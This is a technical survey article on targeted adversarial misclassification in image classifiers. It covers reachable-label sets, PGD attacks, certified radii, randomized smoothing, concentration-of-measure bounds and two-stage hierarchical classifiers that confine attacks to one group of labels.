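# Which adversarial misclassifications are possible when a classifier's labels share structure or features

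## Targeted attacks and what it means for a wrong label to be reachable

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which can return a wrong label when an image is changed slightly, often by too little for a person to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues framed it as a security problem, while Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named it.

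Much of the research since then has examined whether an attacker can cause any error, but some errors are more serious than others. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, give the example of a car that has to recognise traffic lights. Its designers might tolerate a green light misread as yellow, but they would want a guarantee that the network never confuses green with red. Whether such a guarantee is possible may depend on how the labels relate to one another. An attacker won't necessarily find it easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as a truck, even though cats look more like dogs.

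### Scores, budgets and targets

A classifier with four labels (cat, dog, truck and ship) receives a photograph of a cat. From the pixel values, the network computes one number per label, called a logit or score, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. In this example, the scores are 5 for cat, 4 for dog, 1 for truck and 0 for ship. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1 (here about 0.72, 0.26, 0.01 and 0.005), which people usually read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label with the highest score also has the highest softmax value.

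An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixel values, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed for $\delta$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual ways of measuring that size. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. None of these distances matches human perception exactly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that an $L_2$ budget of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses budgets of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small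 photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

An untargeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds when the classifier returns any label other than cat, the source label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it returns a particular wrong label, such as truck, the target label. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can perform a slower untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for each wrong label and keeping the successful result closest to the original image. They also report separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target, which matters because the average success rate over random targets can be high even when a few targets are not reachable.

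### How attackers search and how defenders train

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. To turn the cat into a truck, it works like this:

1. Start from the photograph, or from a random image within the budget around it.
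2. Compute the loss for "truck", a number that is large when the network gives truck a low probability, and its gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on that loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, pull it back to the nearest image inside. Under $L_\infty$ this only means clipping each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
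5. Repeat, typically for some tens of steps, and check the label.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, \text{truck}))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pull-back in step 4. The untargeted version puts cat in place of truck and a plus sign in place of the minus, so the search climbs away from the correct label instead of descending towards a wrong one.

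This kind of search can stop without finding the strongest perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted the untargeted version from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist.

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. The procedure attacks each training image within the budget, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked version, and so works towards

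$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Brau and colleagues report that the best accuracy under attack is now 74%, for a network trained using 300 million synthetic images. Both accuracies under attack were measured against known attacks. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because its inner search only approximates the worst case.

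### Failed attacks, impossible attacks and labels that no input receives

Call a label reachable from an image $x$ if the classifier $f$ returns it for at least one image within the budget. The set of reachable labels is

$$A_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, j : f(x') = j \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

This set depends on the image and the budget, and it never shrinks as the budget grows. An untargeted attack on the cat exists exactly when the set contains a label besides cat, and a targeted attack towards truck exists exactly when it contains truck. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls it "targeted safety" when a given class is missing from the set, and Gopinath and colleagues extend the idea from single images to whole regions of similar images. A certified radius is a distance within which the label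 provably never changes, but that label may be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a fox for a cat, the certificate shows only that it makes the same mistake on nearby images.

People report three quite different findings as "the attacker could not get truck".

The weakest evidence that a wrong label is unreachable is a failed attack. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to blunt attacks, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote better attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. Even a good attack can miss errors in a network trained without defensive distillation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with an exact method on a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4. PGD produced errors on 39.22% of test images, but errors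 were possible on 48.98%.

A stronger finding, that no image within the budget receives the label, requires a proof. Tjeng and colleagues wrote the network as a set of linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables for its internal units, and a solver then either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. The general problem is NP-complete, so solving time can grow very quickly with network size; their largest network had about 107,000 units. To save work, their program first discarded every label whose highest possible score within the budget fell below the lowest possible score of some other label. Discarded labels are provably unreachable, so their count is a direct but partial measure of the reachable set. At a budget of 0.1, the program discarded on average 6.87 of the ten digit labels for one network, 3.14 for an adversarially trained one and none for a third. The score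 bounds were too loose to rule out any labels for the third network, but the full solver still certified at least 69% of test images against every wrong label.

The strongest finding is that no input receives the label, whatever the budget. Such labels are rare in practice. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports them in 13 of 150 language and translation models. If no input is classified as truck, then no image near the cat is, so every attack within the budget fails. But attacks can also fail to find a nearby truck image that exists, and even if there is none near the cat, other inputs may still be classified as truck.

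### How far one label must travel to overtake another

Exact solvers do not scale to large networks, but a simple inequality often excludes some targets. The gap between the cat and truck scores is 4. Suppose that this gap can change by at most $L$ for every unit of distance between two images. After a perturbation of size $d$ the gap is still at least $4 - Ld$, which is positive as long as $d < 4/L$. In general, with source $y$ and target $j$, the target cannot overtake the source within a distance of

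$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{L}.$$

Let $L = 2$. (This would hold, for instance, if no single score could change by more than 1 per unit of distance, since two scores moving in opposite directions close a gap at twice that rate.)

| Wrong label | Score | Gap to cat | Radius | With a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | not excluded |
| Truck | 1 | 4 | 2 | excluded |
| Ship | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | excluded |

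The ordinary certified radius is the smallest of the three, 0.5, so it guarantees nothing at a budget of 1. The separate radii still guarantee that no attack within that budget can change the answer to truck or ship. They don't rule out dog, but this does not show that dog is reachable. The inequality assumes that the gap closes at the maximum rate all the way, and a real network may have no path along which that happens.

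Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the bound by adding up the gradient of the score difference along the straight line from the original image to the altered one. The bound is exact for linear classifiers. In their proof, $L$ only has to hold in a ball around the original image, provided that the perturbation stays inside the ball. This local constant can be much smaller than a global one, because a good classifier's scores are nearly constant over large regions and change steeply between them, and a global constant has to cover the steep changes. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller. The constant may also differ between pairs of labels. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a separate constant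 for each pair and takes the smallest resulting radius.

A large gap guarantees little robustness unless $L$ is small. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin (the gap between the top score and the runner-up) around a CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary 56-layer network. It fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, a rate of nearly 150 per unit. At that rate, the truck in the example would be safe only within a distance of 0.027, rather than 2. For a network built to have a known, small $L$, the certified radius around the same image was about 0.24, which by their formula requires a margin of only about 0.34.

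A targeted attack towards truck must make truck outscore cat, but that alone does not make the classifier return truck. Suppose a perturbation of size 2.5 changes the scores to cat 2, dog 4.5, truck 3 and ship 0, which $L = 2$ permits. Truck now beats cat, but the classifier returns dog. Gopinath and colleagues note that their method, which searches for inputs where a wrong label outscores the correct one, can therefore find inputs that are not targeted adversarial examples. Proving that truck never beats cat, or that it never beats dog, is enough to rule out truck. If the gap between dog and truck, which is 3 at the original input, could change by only 1 per unit of distance, truck would be unreachable within a distance of 3 rather than 2, even though dog is itself a wrong answer.

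Their MNIST results are consistent with low scores being the hardest to raise. They searched around ten clusters of training images for inputs on which a given wrong label outscored the correct one. Around eight of the clusters, they found such an input for every wrong label. Around each of the two densest, they found one for every wrong label except the label with the lowest score at the cluster's centre.

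### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing obtains a known $L$ from any classifier by replacing it with a slightly different one. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label the original, or base, classifier gives most often to copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change within an $L_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

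Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ is the same probability for the second most common label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

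Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies cat, 8% dog, 1% truck and 1% ship. Then $R$ is about 0.67. Brau and colleagues show that the formula for $R$ is the pairwise bound with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as the score and $L = 2/\sigma$, so it works for any chosen target. If the target is truck, using its 1% in place of dog's 8% raises the radius to about 0.90.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, and nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them from many noisy copies of the input, using a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$. The certificate therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and it covers only the smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius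 of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

### Grouping, common features and overlapping directions

So far the labels have been a bare list. Real labels are related, and in more than one sense.

People can sort a classifier's labels into groups. Cat and dog are fine-grained labels within the group "animal", and truck and ship are within "vehicle". In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) group road signs by shape and argue that a two-stage classifier that identifies the shape first limits an attacker to target labels with that shape.

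Labels can also share features, which are properties of the image that the classifier uses as evidence. For example, fur might raise the scores of both cat and dog. A perturbation that hides the fur and lowers both scores equally doesn't change the gap between them, but it narrows the gap between cat and truck.

Labels can also overlap inside the network. A typical classifier ends by reducing the image to a list of numbers and scoring each label by how well the list lines up with that label's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a widely used image network, scores the 1,000 ImageNet labels from only 512 numbers. A thousand directions cannot all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions, so moving the list towards one label's direction also changes the scores of other labels, including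 some unrelated in meaning.

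## Whether high-dimensional images make every wrong label reachable

According to one geometric argument, the relations between labels don't limit which misclassifications an attacker can cause. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, which a classifier divides into one region per label. In so many dimensions, any region that isn't extremely small lies close to almost every point. If every label has such a region, an attacker can make a small change to almost any image to get any label, whether the labels are cat and dog or cat and truck.

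### Concentration of measure

If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible images fill an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Images with an average brightness of at most 0.5 make up half of this cube. A random noise image from the brighter half typically has an average brightness only about $0.29/\sqrt{n}$ above 0.5, so an attacker can move it into the darker half by lowering every pixel value by that amount. The $L_2$ size of this change is about 0.29, however large $n$ is. By contrast, two random images with CIFAR-10's dimensions are about 23 apart, and opposite corners of that cube are 55 apart. More than 99.9% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 of the darker half.

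Mathematicians call the general version of this fact concentration of measure. Any set that fills at least half of the cube, whatever its shape, has nearly all of the cube close to it. The volume farther away than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\alpha(\varepsilon) \le e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2},$$

which is about 4% at a distance of 1 and less than four parts in a million at a distance of 2.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used a slightly sharper form of this inequality to bound the robustness of every possible classifier. Take a label $i$ whose region fills at most half of the cube. The other labels together fill at least half, so nearly every point lies within a short distance of one of them. The only points safe from an untargeted attack are those more than $\varepsilon$ inside region $i$, and their volume is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.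 Images of class $i$ may be more common among the safe points than elsewhere, but at most by a factor $U_i$, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. (Uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere.) A random image of class $i$ is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

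The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects to $\pi$.

The bound is useful only when $U_i$ is small. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in $L_2$, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 85% for a class of pure noise, but it drops to zero once $U_i$ reaches 6.9. Suppose a class is spread evenly over images whose pixel values all lie within half of the brightness range. Then $U_i = 2^n$, and with $n = 3{,}072$ the bound stays below zero until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

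Adding dimensions can therefore leave the true limit on robustness unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that if a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is enough to fool all classifiers of the small digits, one of size $b\varepsilon$ is enough when the image is $b$ times as wide, and vice versa. The change per pixel is the same, because $U_i$ grows exactly as fast as the exponential term shrinks. In their experiments, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 dimensions, was far easier to fool than a classifier of digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers $U_i$.

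### From any wrong label to a chosen one

The argument so far covers only untargeted attacks. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, thought that it could not be extended to targeted attacks, since an image near the edge of its region probably has only one other region just across the boundary. They offered a different argument for targeted attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. A typical network is piecewise linear, so with $m$ labels, changing about $m$ pixels is enough to move all $m$ scores to chosen values. On MNIST, they found a set of 11 pixels that could turn a 7 into any other digit, and found no such set of 10. But their argument limits only the number of pixels changed, not how much each one changes, so it doesn't apply to $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budgets.

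Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to chosen targets. They express the size of a perturbation as its mean squared error (MSE), $\gamma = \varepsilon^2/n$, which is the average squared change per pixel value. Let $V_j$ be the volume of the region labelled $j$. Their theorem requires that $U_i$ is finite and that some volume $V_0 > 0$, which does not depend on $n$, satisfies $V_j \ge V_0$ for every label. Take a random image $x$ of class $i$ and any target $j \ne i$. Then with probability at least

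$$1 - U_i\,e^{-\pi n\gamma},$$

the classifier either labels $x$ as $j$ already or labels as $j$ some image $x'$ with

$$\frac{\|x'-x\|^2}{n} \le \gamma^{i\to j}, \qquad\text{where } \gamma^{i\to j} \to \gamma \text{ as } n \to \infty.$$

The difficulty is that the truck region may fill much less than half of the cube. The proof gets round this by enlarging it first:

1. Choose a distance $\varepsilon_0$ large enough that $e^{-\pi\varepsilon_0^2} < V_0$.
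2. The points within $\varepsilon_0$ of the truck region must then fill at least half of the cube. If they didn't, the remaining points would fill more than half, and concentration would put all but a volume of $e^{-\pi\varepsilon_0^2}$ within $\varepsilon_0$ of those remaining points. The truck region would have to fit into what was left over, which is smaller than $V_0$.
3. Because the enlarged region fills at least half of the cube, expanding it by a further $\varepsilon$ covers all but a volume of $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$.
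4. An image of class $i$ falls into the uncovered part with probability at most $U_i e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, which is $U_i e^{-\pi n\gamma}$.

Choosing the target thus costs an extra distance of about

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}.$$

The extra distance is 0.86 if the smallest region fills a tenth of the cube, 1.48 if it fills a thousandth and 2.10 if it fills a millionth. It does not depend on $n$, but $\varepsilon = \sqrt{n\gamma}$ grows with $n$ when $\gamma$ is fixed, so the extra distance shrinks relative to $\varepsilon$. With ten labels of equal volume and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, the guaranteed MSE for a chosen target is 3.1 times $\gamma$ for colour images of 64 × 64 pixels and 1.26 times $\gamma$ for 400 × 400.

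The proof depends on the source class only through $U_i$ and on the target only through its minimum volume, so the guarantee holds for each pair separately and is the same for cat to dog as for cat to truck. Grouping labels helps only an attacker who would accept any label in the group. If truck and ship each fill a tenth of the cube, the extra distance in the guarantee is 0.86 for an attacker who needs truck specifically and 0.72 for one who would accept either.

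An accurate classifier may not meet the volume condition for every label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that such a classifier must give every label a substantial share of the cube, and they point out that the average share of $m$ labels is $1/m$, but an average puts no lower limit on the smallest share. If the photographs of trucks fill almost none of the cube, a classifier can recognise them all while labelling almost none of the cube as truck.

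### Real classes fill very little of the cube

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the theory's assumptions on three image collections: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food dishes in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures labeled by which of ten image generators made them. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. The average $\lambda$ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, where the volume is roughly $e^{-80{,}000}$. The other two collections showed the same trend.

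A class confined to such a box has a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere, which violates the theory's requirement that $U_i$ be bounded. The untargeted guarantee would hold at high resolution only if $\pi\gamma$ exceeded $\lambda$. Even at the seeds' lowest average $\lambda$, 0.80, that would require changing each pixel value by about half of the full brightness range. The attacks in the same study typically needed an MSE between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. The boxes may be too small, because the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class and the experimenters filled out the sample with flipped, cropped and filtered copies. But $\lambda$ would have to fall to about 0.0003 for the guarantee to apply at an MSE of $10^{-4}$.

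A class is localized if nearly all of its images lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with $n$. (Pal, Sulam and Vidal call such a class "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure.) In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), they had already proved that a classifier with low error under attack can exist only if at least one class is localized. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be. This is because a robustly classified image lies at least $\varepsilon$ inside its region, and trimming $\varepsilon$ from the edge of a high-dimensional region leaves exponentially little volume.

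Two localized classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues added a condition on separation. Suppose that each class has all but a fraction $\delta$ of its images in its own set, and at most a fraction $\eta$ of them within $2\varepsilon$ of any other class's set. Then some classifier has an error under attack of at most $\delta + \eta$. This classifier assigns each label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of that label's set and resolves the overlaps. For the images it protects, every wrong label is unreachable, whether or not it is related to the correct one.

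The proof gives no general way to train such a classifier from examples, and nobody has shown that photographs meet the separation condition. The box measurements don't show whether they do, because the full collections are also localized, with $\lambda$ between 0.43 and 1.17 at 32 × 32 pixels. Much of the effect therefore comes from photographs in general filling little of the cube.

Another estimate suggests that concentration isn't what limits today's classifiers. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for sets of CIFAR-10 images that could contain a classifier's errors while having as few other images as possible within the budget. At 8/255 in $L_\infty$, they found that concentration would allow a robustness above 93%, compared with 74% for the best network. They did not produce a classifier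 that robust, and finding one may be much harder than showing that concentration doesn't rule it out.

### Measured costs of choosing the target

Real classifiers are nevertheless easy to attack, and reaching a chosen wrong label takes only a moderately larger change to the image than reaching any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on their three collections, using four network designs, four kinds of training or defence (including adversarial training), and the same pictures shrunk to four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Their attack followed the gradient until the label changed, with no effective limit on the size of the change, and they recorded the MSE that sufficed for 90% of images. They then compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust network at each resolution. The table gives the targeted MSE divided by the untargeted MSE, so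 a value of 4 means the targeted attack moved the image twice as far.

| Images | Target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Seeds | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
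| AI-generated | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

The difference between the two errors is smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64 in every row, but the ratio does not always fall. For the AI-generated pictures, the ratio is the same or higher at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the ratio is sensitive to numerical noise when perturbations are so small. Another possible reason is that the most robust network changes with resolution, so the design and defence differ between some columns. Only the food rows use the same design and defence at every resolution, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and their average ratio falls steadily.

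The perturbations are small in absolute terms. For the hardest seed target, the typical change per pixel value was about 16 of the 255 brightness steps at 64 × 64 and 3 at 400 × 400. Untargeted attacks needed about 7 and 2 steps at those resolutions. The total $L_2$ distance rose, however, from 2.9 to 4.6 for untargeted attacks on seeds, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. Attacks are therefore easier at high resolution when measured by the average change per pixel value, but would not be easier under a fixed $L_2$ budget.

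The experimenters also compiled an attack matrix, a table with a row for each source label and a column for each target. They don't print it, but they report finding a successful attack for every pair. Some targets needed much larger perturbations than others, but the published results are averaged over sources, so they don't show whether those targets were unrelated to the source.

### How many regions surround one image

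Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, searched for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign each of many images its own randomly chosen label. He used ordinary gradient descent on the average loss over all the images. Against a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet labels, this succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. Another perturbation, added to a photograph of a ship at increasing strengths, took it through ten different labels in a prescribed order.

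Fort used these results to estimate how many separate high-confidence regions surround an image. Suppose there are $N$ regions, each carrying one of $C$ labels at random, and the labels around different images are independent. A shift that lands in some region for each of $k$ images gives all of them their intended labels with probability $C^{-k}$, so for a successful shift to exist, $N$ must be at least about $C^k$. With 1,000 labels and 100 images, that is $10^{300}$ regions around every image, so each label would have an enormous number of them.

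The independence assumption is crude, and Fort acknowledges that the perturbations were large compared with the usual 8/255. The estimate therefore doesn't show that all 1,000 labels are reachable within a standard budget. Fort also found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels were easier to attack in this way than networks trained on the real labels. That might mean that real labels make a network somewhat harder to attack, but a network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise its training images, and that alone could make it more fragile.

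In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the regions more directly. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most looked like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, so even a meaningless target can have a high-dimensional region.

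Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images were farther from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will persist until these regions shrink to something like human categories. But their comparison only shows a correlation, and robust training could plausibly produce both the smaller regions and the higher accuracy. The size of the regions does differ greatly between networks that classify the same photographs, so how close every label is depends at least partly on the network rather than on high-dimensional space.

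### Which conditions a structured classifier could break

For ordinary classifiers, the evidence that every wrong label is reachable comes from experiments, because real images violate the theorem's assumptions. Those experiments let each attack continue until it succeeded. Under a fixed limit on perturbation size, a target label that needs twice the distance of an untargeted attack may be unreachable even when the untargeted attack succeeds.

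All 192 networks in the resolution study chose from a flat list of labels, and none of the attacks tested a classifier that groups its labels. The theorem would cover such a classifier even if it decided in two stages, because the theorem applies to any division of the cube into labelled regions. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a designer has to break one of its conditions, and localized classes can make this possible. If the region of a dangerous target shrinks exponentially, as $V_j = e^{-cn}$, the extra distance becomes $\sqrt{cn/\pi}$, which grows as fast as $\varepsilon$ instead of becoming negligible. The rest of the cube must still have some label, and an attacker can target that label instead.

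Shafahi and colleagues point out that letting the classifier answer "don't know" can get around this, because all the labelled regions can then be small at once. An attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region, but the classifier would then refuse to answer rather than give the chosen wrong label.

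## Two-stage classifiers that confine attacks to one group of labels

A designer can prevent an attacker from causing a dangerous label by consulting only a classifier that cannot return it. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues proposed a two-stage design based on this principle in *Enhancing ML Robustness Using Physical-World Constraints* (2019), which they revised later that year as *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*. A root classifier picks a group of labels, and a leaf classifier for that group picks a specific label within it.

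The main example is a car that has to recognise 43 German road signs. A sticker can change how a stop sign looks to a camera, but the sign stays octagonal. The car therefore gets the shape from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and uses the camera image only to choose among signs of that shape. A round sign could still be any of 23 signs, but an octagonal sign can only be a stop sign, so that group needs no leaf classifier.

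### What the root has to guarantee

Suppose that the classifier for cat, dog, truck and ship works in two stages, with "animal" and "vehicle" as the groups. If the root returns "animal" for every image within the budget, the animal leaf makes every final decision, and it gives truck and ship a probability of zero. Writing $g$ for the root and $G$ for the group it picks at the original image,

$$g(x') = g(x) \text{ for all } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_\varepsilon(x) \subseteq G.$$

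The statement holds for any leaf, even an extremely fragile one. If the root alone has a certified radius, no perturbation within that radius can produce a label outside the group.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call a property like shape an invariant and say the attacker must preserve it. That constraint applies to the sign itself, but the guarantee depends on the root's output. If the root inferred shape from camera pixels, the right sticker on an octagonal sign could make it output a circle.

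A toy problem devised by Tsipras and colleagues shows how valuable a property can be if attackers cannot change it. Each input has one feature that matches the correct label 95% of the time and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. Averaging the weak features gives nearly perfect accuracy, but an attacker who can shift each of them a little can reverse the average. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs then has at most 19% accuracy under attack. If the attacker cannot change some of the weak features, a classifier can average those and ignore the rest. When each weak feature leans towards the correct label by $\eta$ standard deviations, $9/\eta^2$ protected features are enough for over 99% accuracy, with or without an attack.

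The guarantee also holds only if the root's decision is final. Some designs multiply the probabilities from the two stages. Suppose the root gives animal 0.6 and vehicle 0.4, the animal leaf gives cat 0.5, and the vehicle leaf gives truck 0.9. Cat then scores 0.30 and truck 0.36, so the classifier returns truck even though the root gives animal a higher probability than vehicle. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) combines coarse and fine networks this way, and attacks computed on its coarse network alone were weaker than attacks computed on the combined classifier.

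### As robust as its weakest part

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a lower bound on the robustness of the whole. Call the root $f_1$ and the two leaves $f_2$ and $f_3$. An attacker who wants any error has to change the root's decision, or leave it alone and change a leaf's. Leaving the root alone is an extra restriction, so dropping it can only make the leaf attack cheaper. If no perturbation smaller than $R_1$, $R_2$ or $R_3$ changes the respective part, then every successful perturbation satisfies

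$$\|\delta\| \ge \min(R_1, R_2, R_3).$$

If the root sends the original image to $f_2$, the bound can be tightened slightly by dropping $R_3$, because $f_3$ has no influence until the root's decision changes, and that already requires a perturbation of size at least $R_1$. Since the groups have no labels in common, every change in the root's decision also changes the final label. Therefore, for any norm, the smallest perturbation that causes an error is exactly the smaller of two perturbations, the smallest that changes the root's decision and the smallest that changes the decision of the image's own leaf.

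Attacking the root and the leaf separately and keeping the smaller perturbation is therefore optimal for an attacker who will accept any error, provided that each search finds the smallest perturbation for its stage. It also follows that the two-stage classifier is more robust than a flat one on a given image only if the root and the leaf are each more robust than the flat classifier on that image.

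### The cost of changing two decisions

A particular target in another group is harder to reach. To turn the cat into a truck, the attacker has to make the root return "vehicle" and the vehicle leaf return "truck" on the same image. Let $r_1$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the root return "vehicle", and $r_2$ the size of the smallest one that makes the vehicle leaf return "truck". A perturbation that does both has size at least $\max(r_1, r_2)$.

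If the root and the leaf read separate coordinates of the input, the attacker has to make two separate changes. In $L_2$ they add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle, to

$$\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2}.$$

With $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_2 = 0.4$, reaching truck takes a perturbation of size 0.5 if the two decisions use separate coordinates. If they rely on the same features, one change may change both decisions, and a perturbation of 0.4 can be enough. A limit of 0.45 would then allow the attack, whereas it would prevent it with separate coordinates. The root's distance of 0.3 is a lower bound in both cases, so sharing features cannot break a root certificate and can reduce only the extra protection from the second decision.

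A linear approximation covers the cases in between. Suppose that the root changes once the image has moved $r_1$ in one direction, the leaf gives the target once it has moved $r_2$ in another, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The cost is $\max(r_1, r_2)$ if $c$ is at least the smaller distance divided by the larger. Otherwise it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2c\,r_1 r_2}{1-c^2}}.$$

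| Cosine between the two directions | Cost when $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_2 = 0.4$ |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.40 |

Shared features can also protect a target. If increasing a feature moves the root toward "vehicle" but moves the leaf away from "truck", the cosine is negative and the attacker needs a larger perturbation than two unrelated changes would require.

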